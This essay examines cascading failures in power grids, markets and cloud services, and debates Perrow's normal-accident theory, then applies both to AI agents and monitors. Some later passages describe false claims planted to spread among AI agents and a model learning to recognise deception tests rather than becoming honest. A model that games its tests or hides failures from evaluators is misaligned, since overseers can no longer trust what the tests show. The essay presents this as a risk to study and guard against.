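Failures spread between power lines through overload. When a line carries more than its limit, protective equipment disconnects it, and the electricity shifts at once to other lines, some of them far away. For example, three lines might share a load equally, each with a limit of 100 units. If each carries 60 and one disconnects, the other two carry 90 each and stay connected. If each carries 70 and one disconnects, the other two must carry 105 each, so they disconnect as well.

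The same initial fault can have different effects depending on how much spare capacity a system has. Dobson and colleagues show this with a simple model of 1,000 components, in which every failure adds a little load to all the others. When the average component starts at 60 percent of its limit, each failure causes an average of 0.5 further failures (λ = 0.5). At 80 percent λ is 1, and at 90 percent it is 2. With the average load at 90 percent, a small disturbance has an 80 percent chance of bringing down all 1,000 components.

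Failures can also spread because people and organisations react to what others do. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) describes a network in which each member switches from one state to another once a certain fraction of its neighbours have switched. The switch could be adopting a new technology or joining a riot, and the same rule can describe defaults. For example, a bank that fails if it loses a fifth of its loans will fail when one of four borrowers with equal loans defaults, but not when one of ten does.

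Under this rule, extra connections give a failure more routes but also make each neighbour count for less. Very large cascades therefore happen only in networks with neither too few connections nor too many. A small shock can start one only if the members that a single neighbour can tip are linked to each other across the network. In the denser networks where this is still possible, nearly every shock dies out, but on rare occasions one spreads to almost every member. That shock may look just like the harmless ones, so a long run of harmless failures is only weak evidence that the network is safe.

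A third route is mutual dependence. For example, power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which each component relies on one partner in the other network. A component stops working if its partner does, or if it loses its connection to the main body of its own network. If some power stations fail, the computers that rely on them stop, which cuts off other computers and causes more power stations to fail.

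If the connections are random and each component has four on average, a single network keeps a working core until about 75 percent of its components have failed at random. Two mutually dependent networks both collapse after an initial loss of about 39 percent in one of them. The core of a single network shrinks gradually to nothing, but the dependent networks collapse abruptly, with about 31 percent of components still working just before that threshold and practically none just beyond it.

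This model has no backups, which makes it much more fragile than most real infrastructure. A control computer with a battery, or a power station that its staff can run by hand, stops the failure from spreading for a while.

The last mechanism, common-cause failure, doesn't require failures to spread from neighbour to neighbour. One cause disables several safeguards that were meant to be independent. A fault in any widely used component can similarly cause failures everywhere it is used at once. If a bad software update stops 1,000 machines, the cascade starts with 1,000 failures, and the expected total is 1,000/(1 − λ), which is still 1,000 when λ is zero.

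### What blackout records show

Electricity companies log every failure of a major power line, so λ can be measured. In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) measured it using 14 years of records from a large North American utility. They treated failures less than an hour apart as one cascade, and began a new stage whenever more than a minute passed between failures. Of the 6,687 cascades, 84 percent ended in the first stage. On average, each failure led to 0.28 more.

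In cascades that involved bad weather, λ was 0.55, and in the others it was 0.13. Part of that difference probably comes from storms bringing down several lines independently within an hour, rather than from failures spreading. Some initial failures also seem to have shared causes. Exactly two lines failed together at the start of 8.4 percent of cascades, while independent failures would have produced such a start in at most 0.2 percent. More than half of those pairs were adjacent lines, and the researchers suspect substation equipment that disconnects two lines in response to certain faults.

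Huge blackouts are more common than these results suggest. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) likewise puts λ below 1 for blackouts, which means they always die out eventually. If λ were 0.28 every day, huge blackouts would be so rare that nobody would ever see one, but blackout sizes have a heavy tail in North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China, according to the 2007 paper by Dobson and colleagues.

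A likely reason is that λ changes with conditions, and an average doesn't show how high it gets on bad days. Suppose a grid has one initial failure a day, and λ is 0.2 on 99 days out of 100 but 0.99 on the hundredth. The average λ is about 0.21, which implies an average cascade of about 1.3 failures. The true average cascade is 2.2 failures, and nearly half of all failures belong to cascades that start on the hundredth day.

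In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) used records from 1984 to 2006 to estimate how the heavy tail affects risk. They compared large blackouts in the western grid, which cut more than 1,000 megawatts of supply, with medium ones of 100 to 1,000 megawatts. About a quarter of the blackouts above 100 megawatts were large. The researchers calculated risk as probability multiplied by cost. Large blackouts carried nearly three times the risk of medium ones if cost grows in proportion to size, and about twelve times if it grows somewhat faster, as the researchers think it does.

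They also found that one year of data is a poor guide to the long-run average size, which was about 1,500 megawatts. In roughly two years out of three, the year's average would be below 1,000, making the grid look safer than it is. If a new technology's accidents also have a heavy tail, anyone judging it by its first few years of small accidents would have the same problem.

Dobson and colleagues have a theory about why power grids run so close to the dangerous point, where λ is 1. A grid with plenty of spare capacity has few blackouts, so companies save money by sending more power through it. After a large blackout, they add capacity and change procedures. These two pressures keep the grid near that point. Measures that suppress small blackouts can eventually make large ones more frequent.

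The theory is contested. Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, found that the gaps between blackouts didn't follow the expected pattern and that the number of blackouts varied with the season. Carreras and colleagues replied that the gaps are consistent with random triggers whose frequency changes slowly, and that the timing of triggers doesn't test the theory. The heavy tail is better supported, since several research groups have found it in the North American records.

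### A silent alarm: the blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, and parts of the United States had none for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

The trouble began shortly after 2:14 p.m., when alarm software stalled in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. The operators relied on alarms to learn when a line had failed or reached its limit. FirstEnergy had set up no alarm for a failure of the alarm system itself, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that everything was fine.

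At 2:41 the server that ran the alarms failed. The alarm software moved automatically to a backup server but was still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. A backup server adds little protection if it has to run the same broken program. Automatic messages alerted the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 3:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. They didn't check with the operators, and the alarms stayed frozen.

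Meanwhile, FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines began to touch trees and disconnect. Three of the largest failed between 3:05 and 3:57, and the smaller lines that took up their load then began to collapse. Operators at a neighbouring company and at the regional coordinator called to ask about problems they could see, but FirstEnergy's operators relied on their own out-of-date information and discounted these warnings. By the time the computer staff discussed a full restart with them, at about 3:42, the operators thought the grid was too precarious to lose their remaining computer functions.

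At 4:06 another major line disconnected, and the cascade spread beyond Ohio. By 4:12 the affected region had broken into separate electrical islands. People had about an hour to deal with the problem while it was local. It then spread across the region in about six minutes, far too fast for operators in several states and provinces to work out what was happening.

This was an overload cascade, but it grew so large in large part because the people who could have stopped it didn't know about it. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), an investigation by the organisation that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, attributed the blackout to the decisions and failures to act of the people and organisations involved, rather than to the alarm software or a tree. That is a reasonable judgement about responsibility, but the spread of the blackout still depended on how heavily people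 had loaded the lines.

### Programs reacting to programs: the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At the worst point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent.

In a joint report that September, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, described how an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though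 the market had hardly any real buyers.

An automatic rule at the exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back and the contracts' price began to rise, but many individual shares kept falling for a few more minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

The report's emphasis on a single sale is disputed, and American prosecutors later charged a trader in London with manipulating the same market that day. Still, the selling program seems to have worked as its designers intended. Checking it alone for errors would have found none, because the damage came from a feedback loop between that program and other traders' programs. A person could not have intervened usefully within those 14 seconds, but a simple automatic pause could.

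### A repair that did not end the outage: AWS in 2025

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents computing power and storage to many other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, its DynamoDB database service in northern Virginia became unreachable. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this happened.

Several copies of a program updated the directory that tells other computers where to find DynamoDB. One copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, a second copy had put an even newer list there. The slow copy replaced that list with its old one. The second copy was deleting outdated lists at the time, and it deleted the old list that was now in use. This left the entry with no addresses, and the automation could not repair it.

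AWS's engineers found the problem in 50 minutes and restored the directory at 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the outage began. But the disruption lasted until 2:20 that afternoon, and one service didn't fully recover until the next morning.

The outage continued after DynamoDB recovered because other systems had failed in the meantime. The system that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew a kind of lease on each one, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. When DynamoDB came back, this system had so many leases to renew that they expired before it could finish, and each expired lease added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines.

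Automatic health checks, a safeguard, then made things worse. They tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment failed the checks and the system took it out of service, leaving less capacity for customers. Engineers eventually switched off the automatic removal.

At AWS, the backlog from one failure caused the next, and fixing the first fault did not undo the rest. A simple branching model, in which a failure either causes others or doesn't, misses much of this. The damage at AWS was limited, though. Servers that customers were already running stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still reach those copies. AWS also disabled the faulty automation worldwide until it could correct it.

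### How AI could make failures spread further

Many companies build their products on the same few general-purpose models. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that a minor defect in such a model can affect every setting where people use it, so failures that look unrelated can share a cause. A bad software update can spread failures in the same way, but engineers can usually identify and withdraw the update, while a defect in a model may have no obvious location.

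AIs that share blind spots are worse at catching each other's errors, so those errors spread further. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists using a single model across agents among the factors that make cascades more likely. For example, agents that catch 90 percent of errors in general might catch only half of those that come from a weakness they share with the sender. If ten agents use each output, an ordinary error would get past one of them on average, while an error from a shared weakness would get past five, so λ = *k*(1 − *c*) would rise from 1 to 5.

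In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single false claim in groups of AI agents that work from one another's messages, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In their model, an agent that relies on the claim passes it to a given reader with probability β in each round and drops it with probability δ, so it holds the claim for 1/δ rounds on average. The claim initially spreads when βρ/δ is above 1, where ρ measures how densely the agents read one another. This ratio plays the same role as λ.

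For agents in a decentralised network, the best fit was a β of 0.37 and a δ of 0.025, which means an agent kept the false claim for about 40 rounds. The ratio would be about 15 even if ρ were only 1. In the four arrangements to which the model was fitted, between 82 and 100 percent of the agents ended up holding the claim. The agents passed errors on fairly often, but it is more striking that they so rarely dropped an error once they had it.

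The experiments used planted errors in small groups of agents, which had fewer chances to check their beliefs against reality than they would in most real projects. A programmer, for example, tends to drop a false belief about a piece of software when the program crashes. Xie and colleagues also note that collaboration helps agents filter out independent mistakes, and that the amplification comes from repeatedly reusing the same material. The results therefore don't show that agents in general have a λ of 15. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) offers a similar measure that developers can apply to their own chains of agents, a ratio that is below 1 when errors shrink along the chain and above 1 when they grow.

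AI could also create new loops of mutual dependence. Kolt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI system that controls the water supply used to cool the data centres that run AI systems. A fault in the AI could then cut off the cooling and disable the computers that people need to correct it. They expect much less danger from AI in closed settings with few connections.

### How AI could contain failures

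Speed helps contain failures when AI does the monitoring. Suppose a failure causes two more for every hour it goes unnoticed, and people isolate it once they notice. If they take an hour to notice, λ is 2 and the cascade may run away. If a monitor finds the failure in six minutes, λ is 0.2. In 2003, FirstEnergy's charts went flat and its screens slowed from updating every few seconds to taking as long as 59 seconds, and apparently nobody in the control room realised what this meant. A monitoring system could have picked up both signs within minutes. But the benefit disappears if failures also spread ten times faster because AI agents do the work.

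There is some direct evidence that containment can work among agents. Xie and colleagues added a layer that tracks where each claim came from and intervenes when a doubtful one spreads. It prevented the false claim from taking hold by the end in at least 89 percent of runs.

It also helps to know where to intervene. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents respond to errors in what they receive, and used this to predict how sensitive whole groups would be. The predictions ranked the test conditions quite accurately, with a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. Giving retrieved evidence to the agent their method picked out raised the group's accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and increased the amount of text processed by 16 percent. In the baseline, no agent received evidence, so part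 of the gain must come from the evidence itself and not from choosing the right agent.

AWS's outage started in automation meant to make its service more resilient, and health checks made it worse by disconnecting components that worked. An AI monitor can fail in the same way.

Companies may also use the added safety to run their systems closer to the limit. A grid operator with excellent AI forecasting could run its lines at 90 percent of their limits instead of 80, which doubles λ in the simple overload model. Dobson and colleagues described this pressure long before AI agents existed. I expect AI to lower λ where someone adds it to a system and leaves the spare capacity alone, and to raise λ where it becomes a component that all systems share or a reason to remove spare capacity.

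### Why recorded cascades have stopped

Every cascade on record has stopped, usually for reasons that the simplest models leave out. Electrical protection disconnects a line before it is seriously damaged, so most of the equipment survives a blackout and can restart. Exchanges pause trading, and engineers limit incoming work. Failures can also stop at boundaries, such as the edge of a region or a system that never depended on the broken part. A λ above 1 in one part of a network therefore doesn't imply that everything connected to it will fail.

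Blackouts are the best-documented case, but even for them it is uncertain how large a failure can get. No blackout has ever taken down all of either of North America's two main grids. Carreras and colleagues point out that such an event might be nearly impossible or just too rare to have happened yet, and that we can't tell which from the data.

The recoveries also relied on help from outside. In 2003, power plants beyond the blackout kept running, and repair crews had fuel, roads and money. AWS's engineers had working offices and tools, although some of the tools needed repair first. A cascade that removed several of these at once would last longer and do more damage, but it would still fall far short of extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

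People have to maintain the breakers and boundaries. This means paying for spare capacity that sits idle in most years, testing backups, and keeping systems separate even when joining them would be cheaper. FirstEnergy had a backup server and a team on call, but neither helped. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems even a conscientious organisation will fail to maintain adequate safeguards, because nobody can foresee all the ways the parts may interact.

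## Whether organisations can prevent serious accidents in complex systems

Perrow developed his theory after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He had spent years explaining organisations in terms of power, but he recalls in *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) that he quickly decided something other than power explained this accident. The plant was so complex, and its parts so closely connected, that a few small failures could bring down the whole system.

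### Small faults at Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air system that controlled some valves. At first the plant responded as its designers intended. The turbine shut down, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure around the reactor, and the reactor shut down eight seconds after the first pump stopped. The fuel still gave off about 6 percent as much heat as before, so it needed cooling.

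At Three Mile Island, a relief valve that should have closed within seconds stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but according to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979), the light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close.

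During the Three Mile Island accident, no instrument showed the operators whether water covered the reactor core. The designers had seen no need for one because the vessel was always full in normal operation, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The operators relied instead on the water level in a connected tank. As the core overheated, steam pushed water out of the reactor and into that tank, so the gauge showed a rising level while the reactor was losing water.

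Emergency pumps had automatically begun pouring about 1,000 gallons a minute into the system. The operators had learned in training not to let the system fill completely, because that would make the pressure hard to control. As the gauge rose, they turned off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. If they had left both pumps alone, the accident would have been minor.

The crew had other clues that the relief valve was open. The pipe below it reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure listed 200°F as indicating an open valve. But the valve had leaked slightly for some time, so the crew was used to high readings. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. About two hours into the accident, a representative of the reactor's manufacturer asked on a conference call whether anyone had closed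 the backup valve. The operators closed it at 6:22, when the core was already badly damaged. Accounts differ on whether his question prompted them to do so.

The outer containment at Three Mile Island held in almost all the radioactive material, and studies found no detectable health effects. Other investigations blamed the operators. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators could have prevented the accident, but did not consider their errors the fundamental cause, because their training, procedures and instruments had all misled them.

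### Perrow's grid

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) classifies technologies by their interactive complexity and how tightly coupled they are. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so a change in one part can reach others before anyone can intervene.

| | Simple, linear interactions | Complex interactions |
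|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Rail transport | Nuclear plants |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing | Universities |

Perrow argued that a system that is both complicated and short of slack, such as a nuclear plant, will sooner or later have a "normal accident", in which small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often. A university is also complicated, but it has enough slack that if a lecturer falls ill, somebody else can teach the class next week. A railway has little slack, but people can usually see how one part affects the next.

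Perrow also thought that complex interactions and tight coupling require organisations to distribute authority in opposite ways. Complex interactions can produce situations that no manual covers, so the people closest to the equipment need the freedom to investigate, question the instruments and improvise. Tight coupling leaves no time for this, so people need to carry out prescribed steps at once and without argument. Perrow doubted that an organisation could centralise authority and spread it out at the same time. At Three Mile Island, the operators quickly did what their training prescribed, which was wrong for a situation the training had not anticipated.

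Perrow's remedy was to redesign systems as separate modules, so that a failure in one need not spread to the others and engineers can test each on its own. He thought society should abandon any potentially catastrophic system that could not be divided this way, including existing nuclear power plants.

### Organisations with very few accidents

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others studied hazardous organisations that seemed to have hardly any serious accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) lists the main cases as two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, the management of an electricity grid and firefighting teams.

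The researchers watched people at work, looking for habits that might explain the good records. They found that these organisations worried constantly about failure, learned from small problems, knew their technology thoroughly and had more than one person check important steps. On an aircraft carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing plane, and a senior officer oversees them.

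Their work also suggested an answer to Perrow's dilemma. Weick argued that an organisation can centralise its values and training and then let people make decisions locally, because people who share those values and training will respond to a crisis in similar ways. An aircraft carrier has a strict chain of command, yet even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

This is a good solution for carriers, but Leveson and colleagues point out how much it depends on the situation. The sailor can only move things toward a state that is almost always safe because there is little other traffic near a carrier at sea. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly toward a plane that is taking off from a crossing runway. This has led to near misses. Neither pilot can see enough of the situation to avoid them reliably, so the airport has to change its procedures or runways.

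### What aviation's record shows

Commercial aviation is probably the best evidence that organisations can make a dangerous technology safe. The rate of fatal accidents per flight on large passenger jets is now less than a tenth of what it was in the 1960s, although the planes are more complicated and the skies more crowded. Perrow classed aircraft as complex, tightly coupled systems, in which one would expect accidents to be common.

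Accidents still happen, partly because there are so many flights. If one flight in five million ended in a fatal accident, an industry with 40 million flights a year would average eight a year. The safety record does not settle the argument between Perrow's supporters, who can cite the crashes, and his opponents, who can cite the falling accident rate.

Aviation became safer by learning from crashes. Airlines make millions of similar flights, investigators examine crashes in detail, and manufacturers and regulators then change designs and procedures throughout the industry. A crash kills hundreds of people at most, so the industry survives to apply the lessons. Developers of other technologies cannot rely on this method for accidents that could end civilisation, although they might still learn from smaller accidents if these have the same causes as the large ones.

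### Whether any record could refute Perrow

Perrow's theory is hard to test because "inevitable" does not specify a rate. If a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year, a disaster is inevitable in the very long run, but the plant has a 99 percent chance of going a century without one. A good safety record therefore can't refute the claim that an accident will eventually happen, although a single accident seems to confirm it.

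The grid makes firmer predictions, but it doesn't predict accidents well. Leveson and colleagues note that nuclear weapons are in its most dangerous corner, yet none has detonated by accident. Mining is among the more loosely coupled systems on the grid, but it has historically been very dangerous. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred complexity and coupling partly from how often systems had accidents. If he judged air traffic control to be loosely coupled because it was safe, he couldn't use coupling to explain its safety.

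Another objection is that many famous disasters look like ordinary mismanagement, and Perrow largely agrees. He reserves the term "normal accident" for cases where everyone tries very hard to be safe and the system fails anyway. He therefore excludes Chernobyl, Fukushima, Bhopal, the Exxon Valdez and BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which he blames on management. The company that ran Fukushima, for example, chose to ignore warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

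Three Mile Island may not meet the standard either. Water had leaked into the valve controls at least twice before, and the company had not fixed the problem. The relief valve had also stuck open a year earlier, and the company responded by installing the misleading light. The operators had no specific training in what happens when the reactor's water starts to boil. Complexity made these mistakes much harder to notice and correct, but managers who tried very hard to be safe would have dealt with several of them.

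This concession weakens Perrow's claim that such accidents are unavoidable, but it is not very reassuring. If most disasters come from managers who ignore warnings and cut corners, better management could prevent them. But the managers of a new technology will come from the same population and face similar pressures.

The research on reliable organisations has equally serious problems. It selected organisations for their good records, so it can't show that their habits caused those records. Careless organisations may have had many of the same habits. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also criticise Roberts's test, which counts the times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not. An organisation passes if the count reaches tens of thousands. One that could fail at any second has 86,400 opportunities a day,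 so it could have a fatal accident every day and still pass. The proper measure is accidents per unit of activity, and by that measure Dulac and colleagues consider aircraft carrier landings rather dangerous.

The systems these researchers studied also had advantages that few others have. Air traffic control keeps planes far apart and divides the sky into sectors with limited contact between them, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. Researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. La Porte himself described the organisations as having nearly complete technical knowledge and stable processes. Air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years, partly because attempts to modernise it had failed. So the safest examples are mostly systems with plenty of slack, which is what Perrow's theory would predict.

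### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who investigated the Therac-25 accidents with Clark Turner, thinks that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. A system can therefore be unsafe even if all its parts are reliable, or safe even if some are not. In her view, both schools treat accidents as the result of failing parts, so they argue about whether backups and careful people can make up for the failures.

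The Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft, is her clearest example. When it extended its legs on the way down to Mars, the movement produced a brief signal, as engineers knew it would. The software was written to treat that signal as a sign of landing, so it switched off the engines and the spacecraft crashed. The legs, the engines and the software all worked as specified, but the designers had not considered how the legs and the software would interact. A second copy of the software would also have switched off the engines.

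Decisions that are each reasonable can also be dangerous in combination. In 1987, a ferry capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. According to an analysis that Leveson and colleagues discuss, the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable had each made decisions without knowing how they would affect the other areas. Checking any one of those decisions on its own would not have revealed the danger.

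Leveson rejects the idea that an industry's complexity and coupling are fixed, because engineers largely choose both when they design a system. They can replace a hazardous material with a safe one, make plugs that fit only the right socket, or separate parts that do not need to interact. They can also prepare for accidents without foreseeing every cause, as when they equip a ship with lifeboats. Leveson considers backups among the most expensive and least effective ways to make a system safer.

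Leveson's approach is more useful than Perrow's pessimism because designers can use it to identify what to change. But it doesn't remove the conflict Perrow saw between safety and performance, since simpler and more loosely connected designs are often slower or more expensive. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge this and doubt that telling an organisation to put safety first will help. Putting safety above everything else would mean never launching a spacecraft or running a chemical plant, so managers have to decide how much risk to accept.

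### Why adding safeguards can disappoint

Suppose a plant has four layers of protection, and each fails in 10 percent of emergencies. If the failures are independent, all four layers fail once in 10,000 emergencies. But suppose a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that disables all four at once. That cause occurs in 1 percent of emergencies, so all four layers fail in about one emergency in 100.

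| Layers of protection | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |

Most of the benefit of adding safeguards comes from the second one, and even a hundred would not reduce the risk below 1 in 100. Halving each safeguard's failure rate would cut the risk to a sixteenth if failures were independent, but would only halve it if a tenth of failures still shared a cause. A company that has several safeguards should therefore usually look for shared causes before it adds another.

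Several parts of a system can fail together for a mundane reason. Dulac and colleagues describe a passenger jet that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had installed the oil plugs without their rubber seals. Having three engines protects a plane well if one fails at random, but much less well if mechanics make the same mistake on all of them.

Safeguards can also break without anyone noticing. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil engineer, distinguishes evident failures, which show up in normal use, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre that goes unnoticed until the driver needs it. At Three Mile Island, closed valves kept emergency water from reaching the steam generators for the first eight minutes. This made little difference to the damage but added to the confusion.

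Regular tests reveal hidden failures. If a safeguard breaks about once in ten years and its owners test it once a year, it will be broken about 5 percent of the time. Monthly tests would reduce this to about 0.4 percent. But a test can also leave a safeguard disabled. The valves at Three Mile Island had been shut for a routine test two days before the accident, and workers may have forgotten to reopen them.

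Some safeguards cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for extra safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system contributed to the disaster. Each new safeguard adds something that can fail or interact with the rest of the system. These cases do not show that safeguards are useless on average, since successful ones rarely make the news.

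### Decisions above the operator: Challenger and the 737 MAX

Safeguards can also encourage people to take more risk. The Space Shuttle's booster rockets had joints sealed by pairs of rubber O-rings, so that the second ring would hold if the first failed. On 28 January 1986, in unusually cold weather, hot gas escaped through a joint and destroyed the Shuttle Challenger, killing its crew of seven. The first ring's failure had led the second to fail. According to Leveson and colleagues, the backup had also helped convince managers that the Shuttle would survive a cold launch even if the first ring failed.

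The night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made its boosters argued against launching, and their managers overruled them. Engineers had found damaged O-ring seals after earlier flights. Each time, they and their managers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and recorded the decision through official channels. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that damage the original design did not allow gradually became normal in this way, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. She rejects the common view that NASA's managers knowingly broke the rules.

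A run of successes makes risky decisions look safer than they are. Challenger was lost on the Shuttle's 25th flight. If every flight had a 4 percent chance of disaster, there would still be about a 38 percent chance of 24 successes in a row. The crew at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake on a smaller scale when they became used to a hot pipe.

NASA couldn't have avoided the problem by refusing all exceptions. The Shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and Dulac and colleagues report that NASA had granted over 3,000 waivers that allowed flights with unresolved problems. Almost none of those problems caused an accident. Anyone who has to approve thousands of exceptions will find it hard to tell the dangerous one from the rest.

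The Boeing 737 MAX is a more recent case in which the people meant to check a design failed to stop it. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Software called MCAS could automatically push the plane's nose down, relying on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, the sensor gave false readings and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the first crew did not know it existed.

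The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had delegated much of the work of checking the MAX to Boeing's own employees. Later investigations found that key FAA staff did not know how powerful Boeing had made MCAS during development. Delegation can be reasonable, since a manufacturer's engineers know a plane best, and aviation became very safe while regulators relied on it. But it also means that designers and the people who check their work can share an employer, deadlines and mistaken assumptions, which makes these two layers of protection less independent than they appear.

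The 737 MAX's software did roughly what its designers had asked for, but nobody had dealt with the danger of one faulty sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that accidents of modern aircraft have come from safety requirements that missed a hazard, and none from a failure to verify that a system met its requirements. An organisation can therefore become extremely good at preventing errors of execution and still build something dangerous, which step 5 of the five-step argument overlooks.

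### Where AI belongs on the grid

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) argues that AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Its workings are opaque, it acts quickly, and adding monitors and automatic stops creates more parts that can fail. Companies and armies also compete, so they are tempted to deploy systems before testing them properly. One of Maas's examples is a "flash war", in which rival military systems react to one another faster than people can intervene, as trading programs did in the flash crash.

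Maas allows for two exceptions. AI is less dangerous where people act slowly on its output, such as when a court considers a sentencing recommendation, because they have time to notice mistakes. It is also less dangerous in fields such as healthcare, where everyone involved wants the system to be safe and has reason to share lessons. The first exception holds only if people keep their slow procedures after AI makes faster ones possible.

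Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) judged in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* that AI was already complex but still loosely coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected that to change, and it has. AI agents now run commands, call other programs and work in teams. By the paper's reasoning, many of today's systems have moved toward the combination of complexity and tight coupling that Perrow saw in nuclear plants.

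Bianchi and colleagues add two properties to Perrow's. AI is easily available, so accidents can start in many places, and it is incomplete, since people use it even though it works only part of the time. They treat Chernobyl as an accident of the kind Perrow described, though Perrow denied that it was one. They suggest reducing coupling with a screen that asks the user to confirm an action. Such a screen adds a delay, but the suggestion looks weaker now because only about one tester in seven refused a clearly dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment.

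These applications of Perrow's theory share its weakness of predicting accidents without estimating their frequency or severity. The accidents with agents so far have been fairly small, and engineers can loosen the coupling by limiting an agent's permissions or keeping backups. Still, AI companies lack most of what made the reliable organisations reliable. Their technology changes every few months, nobody fully understands how it works, and their main business is not safety. They can sometimes pause work, as OpenAI did with some of its training for two weeks, but a competitor may use the time to catch up.

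The former ExxonMobil engineer particularly worries about hidden failures. Developers can test whether a model deceives people, and a failed test gives them useful evidence. But if they then train the model to pass that test, it may learn either to behave honestly or to recognise the test. If it learns to recognise the test, the training has hidden the failure. Developers therefore have a reason to keep some tests out of training, though a model may still recognise those as tests.

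### The dispute over ordinary engineering practice

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks that people worried about AI have been too quick to dismiss what other engineers know. In 2021 he called the wholesale rejection of safety practices from other fields "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of otherwise very smart people had made. In 2022 he urged researchers to write a proper specification for AI, even if the process was painful. He imagined hundreds of pages describing how a system should behave in various applications and how much error people could accept.

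Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, replies from his experience working alongside engineers who built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. Those engineers knew exactly what each part had to do and in what conditions. For example, a sensor had to report a given quantity every so many milliseconds, with noise within a set limit. The engineers also had detailed models of how each part worked, which they compared with measurements from many tests.

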